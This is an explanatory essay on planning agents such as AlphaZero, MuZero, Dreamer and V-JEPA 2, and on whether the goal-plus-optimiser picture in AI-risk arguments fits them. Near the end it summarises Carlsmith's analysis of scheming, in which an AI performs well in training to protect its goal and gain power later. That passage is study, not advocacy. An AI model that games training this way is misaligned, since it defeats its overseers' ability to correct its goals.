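# Planning agents with a separate goal and optimiser: AlphaZero, MuZero, Dreamer and the arguments about utility maximisers

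## Background: reward, value, world models and the utility maximiser

A planning agent is a computer program that uses a model of its surroundings to predict the results of different actions, and compares those results to decide how to act. The best-known recent examples come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from numerical feedback. DeepMind's AlphaZero and MuZero search through possible continuations of a game before every move. Dreamer, a family of agents for video games and simulated robots, practises inside a learned model and then acts without searching.

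Many arguments that advanced AI could end in catastrophe start from an agent with two parts, a goal and a general-purpose optimiser that would pursue any goal it was given. Developers don't build the large language models behind today's chatbots from two such parts, but AlphaZero's program does contain a search procedure and a rule for who has won. The arguments may therefore fit agents like AlphaZero better than they fit language models. To judge whether they do, we first need to distinguish "reward", "value" and "utility", which have different meanings but are often confused in the debate.

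### A robot in a corridor

A robot moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right, with a weak solar panel in cell 1 and a charging dock in cell 5. At each time step the robot is in some *state*, which is the cell it occupies, and takes an *action*, which moves it one cell left or right. The environment then returns a new state and a number, the *reward*. Reaching the dock yields 10 and reaching the panel yields 2, and either one ends the run. Every other step yields 0. The *reward function* is the rule that sets these numbers. The designers or the environment supply it, and the robot doesn't choose it. Researchers call a problem of this form a Markov decision process, which means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action.

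A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action. "Always go right" is a policy. In larger problems the policy is usually a neural network, called a *policy network*.

To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole run. This is the *return*, the sum of the rewards with later ones counting for less. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, define it in the usual way (the letter for it varies between authors):

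$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for the action at time $t$, and $K$ sets how many further steps count. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose the robot starts in cell 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. One step left brings 2 at once. Three steps right bring 0, then 0, then 10, for a return of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, so going right is better. If $\gamma$ is 0.4 instead, the trip to the dock has a return of only 0.16 × 10 = 1.6, and the best policy is to go left to the panel. The best policy changes even though the corridor and the rewards stay the same, so the discount factor is part of the definition of the agent's goal, just as the rewards are. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip, the same action can lead to different returns, and the agent's goal is then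 to maximise the *expected* return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities.

### Value functions and world models

A *value function* estimates the return an agent can expect from a given state onwards. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and the policy "always go right", cell 4 has value 10, cell 3 has value 9 and cell 2 has value 8.1. Under "always go left", the values of these cells, in the same order, are 1.62, 1.8 and 2. Value therefore depends on how the agent will behave later, unlike reward, which is zero for stepping into cell 3 under either policy.

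The values of neighbouring states hang together. When the policy takes the robot from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$,

$$V(s) = r + \gamma V(s')$$

and where chance plays a part, the right-hand side is an average. This is the Bellman equation. It spares the agent from following every run to its end, since a good estimate for the next state is enough to produce one for the present state. For five cells a table will do. For chess no table could hold all the positions, so engineers train a neural network to estimate the values, and such an estimate can be wrong. The reward function cannot be wrong in the same sense. It may fail to capture what its designers wanted, but it defines the task that the agent faces.

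Suppose first that the robot could learn where to go by estimating how well each action in each cell tends to turn out. All the estimates start at zero, and the robot wanders about. At some point it steps from cell 4 into the dock, receives 10, and raises its estimate for "right in cell 4". On a later run it steps from cell 3 to cell 4. The reward is 0, but the best estimate in cell 4 is now well above zero, so the robot raises its estimate for "right in cell 3" too. Over many runs the estimates rise in cells further and further from the dock, one cell at a time. This is *model-free* learning, because the robot never predicts where a step will take it.

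A *model-based* robot has a *world model*, a component that predicts what follows from an action. Moerland and colleagues define a model as reversible access to the workings of the environment. The robot can predict what would happen if it went right from cell 3, then go back and try left, as a chess player tries out moves mentally. Without a model, it has to continue from wherever its last action put it.

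Designers can supply the model, as they can for a game with known rules, or the agent can learn it. The simplest way to learn it is by counting: if the robot has gone right from cell 3 ten times and reached cell 4 nine times, the model gives cell 4 a probability of 0.9. Counting becomes impractical when a state has many dimensions, because the table grows exponentially with their number, so neural networks are commonly used instead. The agent also needs a reward for each imagined step. A trained component that predicts these rewards is called a *reward model*, and it is often the easier part to learn because it outputs only one number per step.

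To choose actions with a model, the agent needs a *planner*, a procedure that compares imagined futures and selects an action. This procedure is also called "search". A pure planner computes a solution for the current situation and then discards it. Moerland and colleagues reserve the term "model-based reinforcement learning" for methods that use a model and also keep a learned policy or value function covering all states. AlphaZero meets this definition, although it is given the rules of its games and does not learn a world model.

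### Expected utility

The risk arguments mostly speak of utility, a notion from decision theory, the study of rational choice. The *expected utility* of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\, U(o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P_A(o)$ is the probability of an outcome given the act, and $U(o)$ is its utility, a number for how good or how preferred the outcome is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying the umbrella and staying dry has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without an umbrella has 10. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, since the walker stays dry whatever the weather. Leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2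 and 8, the order of the outcomes is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. A utility function therefore ranks outcomes and also represents how much better one is than another. Only its zero point and the size of its unit are arbitrary, so doubling every utility and adding seven would change no decision.

An *expected-utility maximiser*, or utility maximiser for short, always picks the act that comes out highest:

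$$a^* = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

The symbol "arg max" stands for the action that makes the sum largest. $U$ stays fixed while the agent learns and acts, and the risk arguments rely on this. The formula puts no limit on what $U$ may favour. Contemporary decision theorists typically treat utility as a measure of preference, and the preferences need not be selfish or be about pleasure.

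### AIXI, the idealised case

The robot's designers could draw a map of the corridor. What would an ideal agent do if it had no map and no idea what sort of world it was in? AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, is a mathematical answer to this question. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, describe it as the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits a somewhat simplified version into one line, here in condensed notation:

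$$a_k^* = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \left[ \sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\, =\, x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each $x_t$ consists of the observation and reward $r_t$ that the agent receives at step $t$. The subscript $1{:}m$ denotes the sequence from step 1 to step $m$.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that serves as a hypothesis about how the world works. $U$ is a universal computer, not a utility function. Given a program and a sequence of actions, it outputs a sequence of observations and rewards. The last sum runs over every program that reproduces both the agent's actual past and one particular imagined future. Each program gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This formalises the old advice to prefer simple explanations, since a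 10-bit hypothesis starts out 1,024 times as probable as a 20-bit one.

The square bracket holds the total reward from the current step $k$ to the end of the agent's life at step $m$. The alternating sums and maxima in front of it are the planner. Each sum averages over the world's possible responses, and each maximum assumes that the agent will then make the best available choice. AIXI plans this way to the end of its life before every action. Hutter's formula has no discount factor because a fixed lifetime keeps the total finite, though *Universal AI* theorists also use discounted versions, as in *Quantum AIXI* (2025).

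In the corridor, AIXI would begin with hypotheses that put the reward to the right, others that put it to the left, and infinitely many stranger ones. Each hypothesis is a program, and every step eliminates the programs that predicted wrongly. AIXI needs no special bonus for curiosity. As Genewein and colleagues explain, an action that usefully reduces its uncertainty already raises the reward it can expect later, and AIXI stops exploring once it is sure enough. AIXI isn't given the reward function, so it has to infer what produces the reward, just as it infers everything else about the world.

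AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes that AIXI may never come to act optimally if the weights are badly chosen.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute its choices exactly. Hutter calls them "limit-computable", meaning that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but nobody could tell when it had settled. AIXI's hypotheses cover only computable worlds and AIXI itself is not computable, so in its standard form it cannot represent itself as part of the world it acts in. Hutter describes a cruder version that does run, which replaces the mixture of all programs with a technique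 from data compression and the exhaustive planning with a tree search that uses sampling. It learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a miniature form of poker without being given the rules.

AIXI maximises reward, which makes it narrower than a utility maximiser in general. Reward is a number the agent receives at each step. Utility ranks outcomes, whether or not the agent receives a signal about them. Suppose a wiring fault sends the robot a reward of 10 while it sits in cell 3 with a flat battery. That reward adds to its return exactly as docking would. A utility function that ranks outcomes by the charge in the battery would distinguish the two cases.

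We can describe any reward maximiser as a utility maximiser by treating the whole run as the outcome and the return as its utility. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalise AIXI so that, instead of a sum of rewards, the agent can maximise a utility assigned to each possible history of actions and observations. Part of their motive is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, for which they think a modular utility function that users can specify may be desirable. This kind of utility still depends only on what the agent has done and observed, so two worlds that produce the same history receive the same utility, even if they differ in ways the agent never observes.

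### How developers make a language model

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first and largest, pre-training, a neural network reads an enormous body of text and repeatedly assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the network to reduce the log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The resulting network can continue almost any text, including text that nobody would want from an assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more selective body of material, such as examples of good answers. Often they add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, the answer receives a score,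 and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score comes from human raters, another network trained to imitate raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. In the terms of the corridor example, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, the score is the reward, and the language model is the policy network. Wyeth and Hutter call next-token prediction the primary pre-training method for frontier systems and add that reinforcement learning still plays an important role. A *language-model agent* is a finished model run in a loop with tools and a memory so that it can carry out tasks. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far models that have gone through reinforcement learning come to make decisions implicitly, without a separate planner.

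## How AlphaZero, MuZero and Dreamer choose an action

AlphaZero and MuZero plan at decision time, meaning that they run the planner afresh before each real action and act on the result. They also learn from the results. DreamerV3, the third version of Dreamer, plans only during training. It uses imagined futures to improve a policy network, then takes its actions from that network without comparing futures.

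These agents also differ in where information about the goal enters. In the corridor, the reward function contained all of it. A trained agent also has components, such as a value function, that contain information about the goal because they were trained on rewards. When the agent acts, it may use the original reward function, the trained components or both.

### AlphaZero

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes separate copies of AlphaZero trained for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Each copy contains the rules of its game and uses them to work out which position follows from a move, to recognise when a game has ended, and to score the final position as −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw or +1 for a win. The designers specify no other goal, so capturing a queen does not in itself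 add to the score.

One neural network serves as both policy network and value function:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the board position and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, which start out random. The output $\mathbf{p}$ lists a probability for each move, and $v$ is a single number that estimates the final score.

AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search explores possible continuations one at a time and spends most of its time on the promising ones. The current position is the root of the tree and the moves are its branches. For each branch, the program records the number of visits and the average of the values it has found further along.

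One pass through the procedure is called a *simulation* and has four steps. In *selection*, the program starts at the root and repeatedly follows the branch with the highest score until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built. On the opponent's turns, it follows the move that scores best for the opponent, so that its plan doesn't depend on the opponent making mistakes. In *expansion*, it uses the rules to compute the new position and adds it to the tree. In *evaluation*, the network estimates the value of the new position and gives a probability to each move from there. If the game has ended, the program uses the actual result instead. In *backup*, the program goes back along its path to the root, adding one to each branch's visit count and updating each branch's average value to include the new one.

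During training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations before every move. It adds noise to the network's move probabilities at the root of the search tree, so that it sometimes tries moves the network rates poorly. It then picks a move at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts at the root. In matches it plays the move with the most visits. Visit counts are more reliable than average evaluations, because a high average may come from a single lucky evaluation, while a move collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well.

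### One search by hand

The outcome of a search depends on the score that guides selection. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, give the formula in full. A slightly simplified version is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + 1.25\, P(a)\, \frac{\sqrt{1 + \sum_b N(b)}}{1 + N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average value found so far after move $a$, and is set to 0 before the first visit. $P(a)$ is the *prior*, the probability that the network gave to the move. $N(a)$ is the number of visits to the move, and the sum is the total number of visits to all the moves from this position. The first term favours moves that have turned out well, and the second favours moves with a high prior and few visits. The full formula leaves out the 1 under the square root and adds a logarithmic term to the 1.25,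 which is still only about 0.04 after 800 visits.

Suppose a player can choose between two moves, *a* and *b*. The network assigns a prior of 0.8 to *a* and 0.2 to *b*. Every simulation through *a* returns a value of 0.1 and every simulation through *b* returns 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher is better for the player. The prior therefore favours the worse move, and the search has to correct for this.

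| Simulation | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Move followed | Visits to *a* and *b* afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | *a* | 1 and 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.35 | *a* | 2 and 0 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.43 | *a* | 3 and 0 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | *a* | 4 and 0 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.56 | *b* | 4 and 1 |
| 6 | 0.59 | 0.91 | *b* | 4 and 2 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.82 | *b* | 4 and 3 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.78 | *b* | 4 and 4 |
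| 9 | 0.70 | 0.75 | *b* | 4 and 5 |

The first four simulations all follow *a* because the prior dominates. The score of *b* rises during these simulations, since the total number of visits grows while *b* has none. By the fifth simulation *b* has the higher score, so the search tries it for the first time. It finds a value of 0.6, which raises the score of *b* to 0.91. After nine simulations *b* has five visits and *a* has four. If the search stopped here in a match, AlphaZero would play *b*, although the network had rated *a* four times as probable.

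The tenth simulation narrowly goes to *a*, and after that *b* stays ahead. Over 800 simulations with the same numbers, *a* would receive only about 55. The example is artificial because each move always returns the same value. In a real search, a repeat visit usually reaches a position one move deeper, and the network's estimate for that position may correct the earlier ones.

The formula contains nothing about chess or winning. If the two values were swapped, the same procedure would settle on *a*. Information about the goal enters this search through the values 0.1 and 0.6. Some also enters through the priors, because the network learned them from earlier searches aimed at winning.

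### How AlphaZero learns from its searches

AlphaZero plays against itself and searches before every move for both sides. For each position it stores the share of visits that each move received, written $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and the eventual result of the game, written $z$. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

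The first term grows as the network's value estimate gets further from the actual result. The second grows as the network's move probabilities differ more from the share of visits the search gave each move. The last term discourages very large weights.

In the worked example, the visit shares are 4/9 for *a* and 5/9 for *b*, while the network's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The second term is therefore 0.99. It would fall to its minimum of 0.69 if the network's probabilities matched the visit shares, so training pushes the prior of *a* down from 0.8 towards 0.44. The next search from a similar position then starts with better priors, which leaves more simulations for other parts of the search. Over many games, the network learns to imitate the search, and the search improves because it uses the better network.

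The copy of AlphaZero trained for chess played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialised chips. Silver and colleagues then matched it against Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program, with a minute per move. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it must have been far more selective about which positions it examined.

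When a simulation reaches the end of a game, AlphaZero uses the designers' rule to determine who has won. Everywhere else in the tree, it relies on the network's estimate of what the result under that rule will be.

### MuZero

AlphaZero's search needs a perfect simulator, which exists for chess but not for most of the world. Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced it with three learned functions:

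$$s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t) \qquad r^k,\, s^k = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k) \qquad \mathbf{p}^k,\, v^k = f_\theta(s^k)$$

The *representation function* $h$ turns what the agent has observed so far into a hidden state $s^0$, a block of numbers with no assigned meaning. For Atari games, $h$ takes the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. The *dynamics function* $g$ takes a hidden state and an imagined action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward, so it is both a world model and a reward model. The *prediction function* $f$, like AlphaZero's network, returns move probabilities and a value.

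The search runs as before, except that $g$ supplies the next state where AlphaZero would apply the rules. Atari games also give points along the way, so the backup step has to count them. For a simulation that reaches a leaf $l$ steps from the root, the return is

$$G = r^1 + \gamma r^2 + \dots + \gamma^{l-1} r^l + \gamma^l v^l$$

Suppose a simulation goes two steps deep, the predicted rewards are 0 and 1, and the predicted value at the end is 3. With the discount factor of 0.997 that MuZero uses for Atari, the return is 0.997 × 1 + 0.994 × 3, or about 3.98. Scores in some games reach the thousands, and values that large would outweigh the prior in the selection formula. MuZero therefore rescales the averages in its tree so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1.

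The loss has three main parts, for the reward, the value and the policy:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \left( L^{k}_{\text{reward}} + L^{k}_{\text{value}} + L^{k}_{\text{policy}} \right) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

To compute the loss, the training program takes a stretch of recorded play and encodes the observations up to time $t$. It then feeds the next $K = 5$ actions the agent took into the dynamics function, one after another. At each step $k$ it compares the predicted reward with the observed reward, the predicted value with a target $z$, and the predicted policy with the visit shares from the search at that moment. The three terms in the bracket measure these differences. In board games $z$ is the final result. In Atari it is the sum of the discounted rewards over the next several steps, plus the search's estimate of what would follow.

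This loss does not require the hidden state to reproduce the screen. A *value-equivalent model* is a world model trained only to predict rewards and values correctly, so it can ignore a flickering background that never affects the score. MuZero's model is of this kind, although it also learns to predict which move the search will choose.

When MuZero plans, its only information about the goal is its learned estimates of rewards and results. In AlphaZero, the rules supply the score when the search reaches checkmate. MuZero's search treats finished positions like any others and uses the network's prediction even there. The environment provides the legal moves at the root, but the search has no access to the rules deeper in the tree. MuZero uses actual rewards and results only as training targets.

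This did not weaken its play in tests by Schrittwieser and colleagues. With 800 simulations per move, MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Atari games, which have at most 18 actions, it used 50 simulations. Its median score over 57 games was about 20 times that of human testers and a little above that of the best earlier agent, which was model-free.

### Dreamer

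Dreamer also learns a world model, but uses it for training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Ha and Schmidhuber with first making this approach work at scale on images, in 2018. Their agent had an image encoder, a network that predicted the encoder's output, and a controller that learned from those predictions instead of from real frames. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, which follows the same pattern with more elaborate components.

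DreamerV3's world model is *recurrent*, meaning it keeps a running summary of the past and updates it at every step. An encoder compresses the current image into a short code, and the summary and code together form the model's state. From this state, separate parts of the model predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image itself. Unlike MuZero's model, DreamerV3's must therefore retain enough detail to reconstruct the image. Another part predicts the next code from the summary alone, so the model can keep making predictions without new images.

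Two more networks learn from these imagined sequences: the *actor*, which is the policy network, and the *critic*, which is the value function. Each sequence starts from a state in recorded experience, where the actor chooses an action. The world model predicts the next state, the reward predictor assigns a reward, and the actor chooses again. The sequence ends after 16 steps, and the critic estimates the rewards that would come later.

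Suppose the robot in the corridor is in cell 3, the discount factor is 0.9, and the critic currently estimates the cell's value at 5. In one imagined run, the actor goes right twice, the predicted rewards are 0 and 10, and the return is 9. This is 4 better than the critic's estimate, so training makes "right in cell 3" more probable. In another run, the actor goes left twice and reaches the solar panel, for a return of 1.8. This is 3.2 worse than the estimate, so training makes "left in cell 3" less probable. Training also moves the critic's estimate towards the returns, and the robot doesn't move during any of this.

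When DreamerV3 acts in the real environment, it samples an action from the actor "without lookahead planning", so it doesn't imagine alternative futures. It still needs part of the world model, because the actor takes the model's state as its input, and the encoder and the running summary have to keep working to supply it. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) write in *LeWorldModel* that agents in this tradition no longer need the world model once training is complete, which isn't quite right for DreamerV3.

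In DreamerV3, observed rewards train the reward predictor, and predicted rewards train the critic. Predicted rewards and the critic's estimates together train the actor, and only the actor chooses actions when the agent runs. Altering a trained agent's reward predictor would therefore not change its behaviour until further training changed the actor, whereas a change to MuZero's reward or value predictions could affect its next move.

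Hafner and colleagues trained DreamerV3 with the same settings on more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robots. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a designed series of lessons. An agent that has practised enough beforehand can therefore reach distant goals without searching when it acts.

### PlaNet and TD-MPC2

An agent can also use a learned model of this kind to plan at decision time. PlaNet, Dreamer's direct predecessor from 2018, has a similar recurrent world model and reward predictor but no policy network. Before each action, it draws many random sequences of actions and adds up the rewards that its model predicts for each. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats this several times. It then carries out the first action of the resulting plan, observes what happens, and plans again.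 The sampling procedure is called the *cross-entropy method*, and carrying out only the start of a plan before making a new one is called *model predictive control*.

PlaNet ignores rewards beyond its planning horizon. If the corridor robot planned two steps ahead from cell 2, it would count the panel's reward of 2 on the left but nothing on the right, because the dock is three steps away, so it would go left. TD-MPC2, a later agent for robot control, addresses this problem by adding a value function at the end of each imagined sequence. With a discount factor of 0.9, a good value function would give cell 4 a value of 10. Two steps to the right would then score 8.1, and the robot would go to the dock. TD-MPC2 also has a policy network, which proposes some of the sequences that the planner compares. It combines a planner, a policy network and a value function much as MuZero does, but it chooses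 continuous movements, whereas MuZero as first published chose from a fixed list of actions.

### Dreamer 4

The first Dreamer agents learned from their own experience. For a robot this can be dangerous or slow, so later work has tried to train agents from recordings alone. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) presents Dreamer 4, which learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play without interacting with the game.

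Training has three phases. In the first, a large network, the world model, learns to predict the recorded video from past frames and the players' mouse and keyboard actions. In the second, the developers add a policy that learns to imitate the players and a reward predictor that learns to recognise when a player has completed one of 20 tasks, such as making a pickaxe. In the third, the policy practises inside the world model, and training raises the probability of actions that lead to more predicted reward than the critic estimated. A penalty keeps the policy close to its imitation of the players.

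Dreamer 4 also takes the current task as an input. The policy and the reward predictor receive it, but the developers prevented it from influencing the world model's predictions. Otherwise, the model might learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find diamonds, and predict them whatever the agent did. For a similar reason, the developers trained the world model's predictions only on a general sample of the recordings, without the extra successful episodes used to train the policy.

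Dreamer 4 obtained a diamond in 0.7% of 1,000 test episodes of an hour each, making it the first agent to do so from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for an imitation agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model. Practice in the world model during the third phase made Dreamer 4's policy faster and more reliable, and helped most with the hardest items. This before-and-after comparison bears most directly on planning.

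Dreamer 4's designers still did some of the planning. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to get a diamond. The agent's discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 231 steps away, which is less than 12 seconds of play, counts half as much as an immediate one. At the start of a game, a diamond would therefore carry practically no weight. During the tests, a fixed sequence of task prompts, in an order set by the designers, led the agent from one item to the next. Information about the goal came from this sequence, from the labels for completed tasks, and from the actions of the human players.

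*Dream to Remember* (2026) applies the same approach to robot policies. It trains a small network for each task to classify whether an imagined state counts as success, and freezes these networks before the policy practises. Each imagined step earns a reward of 1 if the network for that task outputs success and 0 otherwise.

### V-JEPA 2 and goals in the form of images

All the agents so far need rewards, or labels that stand in for them, at some stage of training. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Meta that needs neither. One network first learns from over a million hours of video by predicting compact representations, rather than pixels, of hidden parts of each clip. This design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, then learns from less than 62 hours of robot recordings how the representation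 changes when a robot arm moves. The recordings are not labelled with the task or with whether the robot succeeded.

The user states the goal at run time as an image of the desired outcome. The planner looks for the sequence of actions that minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(\hat{a}_{1:T}) = \lVert P(\hat{a}_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1$$

Here $P$ is the world model's prediction of the scene after $T$ imagined actions, starting from the arm's position $s_k$ and the current scene $z_k$. The goal image's representation is $z_g$, and the bars denote its distance from the prediction. V-JEPA 2-AC searches with the cross-entropy method, as PlaNet does, and replans after every action. The user can give the robot a new task by changing only the goal image.

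Assran and colleagues tried it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to the training data. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did so with a box in 65%. Octo, a policy trained by imitation, succeeded in 15% of trials with the cup and 10% with the box. These figures are averages over only 10 trials per laboratory. In a timed comparison, the planner considered 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds and took 16 seconds per action, with a horizon of a single step. A planner with a one-step horizon can only move towards whatever more closely resembles the goal. The designers therefore outlined the plan for the pick-and-place tasks, as with Dreamer 4, by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the arm holding the object and one of the object near its destination.

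LeWorldModel, by Maes and colleagues, is one of several 2026 systems that develop this approach. It learns its representation and its predictions together, directly from images, and plans towards a goal image up to 48 times faster than systems built on large vision models. The main difficulty in such training is *collapse*, where the network gives every image nearly the same representation, so predictions are trivially accurate and every plan appears to reach the goal. LeWorldModel adds a second term to its loss to keep the representations spread out.

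Even without collapse, distance can be misleading. If an agent has to reach a spot in the next room, a position just on the wrong side of the wall may look close even though the route through the door is long. *VJEPA* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to shape the representation so that distances approximate a value function for reaching the goal. *Progress-JEPA* (2026) reports a planner that measures progress with a learned distance on two of its four tasks, and matches or beats LeWorldModel on all four. One of its larger gains, 14.2 percentage points on a cube-moving task, came with the ordinary distance, so it must be due to a better representation. In all these systems, the user supplies the picture and a trained network determines what counts as close to it.

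In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) train a single model that can either act directly from a policy or first compare sampled actions using its world model. Its planning succeeded on 89.7% of tasks that involve physical contact, compared with 28.6% for earlier JEPA planners. Users of such a model can choose after training whether it searches at decision time.

The table sets out these differences for the main agents.

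| Agent | Source of the world model | Source of the goal signal | Search at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Given, as the rules of the game | Rules for who has won, in training and at finished positions in the search; trained value function elsewhere | Yes |
| MuZero | Learned from its own play | Observed rewards and results in training; trained reward and value predictions in the search | Yes |
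| DreamerV3 | Learned from its own experience | Observed rewards train a reward predictor, which trains the critic and actor | No |
| PlaNet | Learned from its own experience | Trained reward predictor | Yes |
| TD-MPC2 | Learned from recorded experience or its own | Trained reward predictor and value function | Yes |
| Dreamer 4 | Learned from recordings of human play | Labels for completed tasks, the players' actions, and task prompts at run time | No |
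| V-JEPA 2-AC | Learned from general video and robot recordings | Goal image at run time, compared in a learned representation | Yes |
| LeWorldModel | Learned from recordings without rewards | Goal image at run time, compared in a learned representation | Yes |

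## What it means for goal and optimiser to be split, and how to test it

The risk arguments' picture of a goal joined to a general-purpose optimiser rests on several assumptions. The blogger nostalgebraist listed them in 2022 in *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. On these assumptions, the AI has a single final goal, which is a fixed part of its structure, and nothing that happens inside the system will change it. The system's outermost loop is an optimisation process aimed at this goal, and it controls which of the system's abilities are used and how. Those abilities may themselves optimise powerfully for sub-goals that differ from the final one. People usually call such a system a *wrapper mind*, because its goal-directed loop wraps around everything else.

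As a program, a wrapper mind would be short. It reads its sensors and updates its estimate of the state of the world. It then generates candidate plans, uses a world model to predict the future that each plan would lead to, and passes each predicted future to a utility function, which returns a number. It carries out the plan with the highest number and starts again:

$$\text{plan}^{*} = \arg\max_{\text{plan}}\; U\big(M(s, \text{plan})\big)$$

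Here $s$ is the estimated state, $M$ is the world model and $U$ is the utility function. The planner uses $U$ only to assign a number to each predicted future. A programmer could therefore replace a $U$ that counts paperclips with one that counts staples without changing any other line of code.

The formula assumes that $U$ gives a sensible number for any future $M$ can predict. In chess this is easy, since a few lines of code can recognise checkmate. But nobody knows how to write a function that takes the internal state of a neural network and returns the number of paperclips in the world. An engineer would have to train such a function on examples, and it could be wrong like any other trained component.

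A capable system may not need a separate goal and optimiser. People's goals change over a lifetime, often with their approval, and people can still plan across many areas of life.

The philosopher Carlsmith draws a related contrast in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. A system with clean goal-directedness has a "goal slot" and a separate "goal-achieving engine". In a system with messy goal-directedness, the goals are mixed up with the heuristics, tastes, impulses and habits of attention that also make the system competent.

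Carlsmith uses the contrast to examine whether a system could protect its goal by trying hard to score well in training. If the slot and the engine are separate, and the system already aims at a high score, training would improve the engine without changing the slot. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to give away. Throughout, a machine alters the altruist's brain to reinforce whatever led to better stacking than expected. On the clean picture, the altruist ends up with the same values and superb brick-stacking skills. Carlsmith finds it more plausible that the altruist would come to love good brickwork and feel revulsion at badly stacked bricks.

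AlphaZero has an almost literal slot for its goal. The rule for checkmate is ordinary code, which training cannot change because it only adjusts the network's weights. Goal and knowledge are less separate in the value network, where the same weights store both knowledge of chess and the tendency to favour positions that lead to checkmate. Training changed both together.

### Three conditions

To apply the contrast to actual programs, one needs conditions that somebody could check. Goal and optimiser are split in an agent to the extent that it meets these three:

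1. Some component encodes what the agent is to achieve.
2. The agent uses this component when it chooses an action.
3. Somebody can replace the component without retraining anything else, and the agent then pursues the new goal about as well as it pursued the old one.

The end of the third condition matters because a programmer can overwrite any part of any program, but the resulting agent may not pursue anything effectively.

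A thermostat meets all three conditions. Its dial encodes a target temperature, it compares the room's temperature with that target whenever it switches the heating, and turning the dial changes the target. A system can therefore have a separate goal and optimiser without being intelligent. Wrapper minds worry people because their optimiser is a powerful planner that works for almost any goal.

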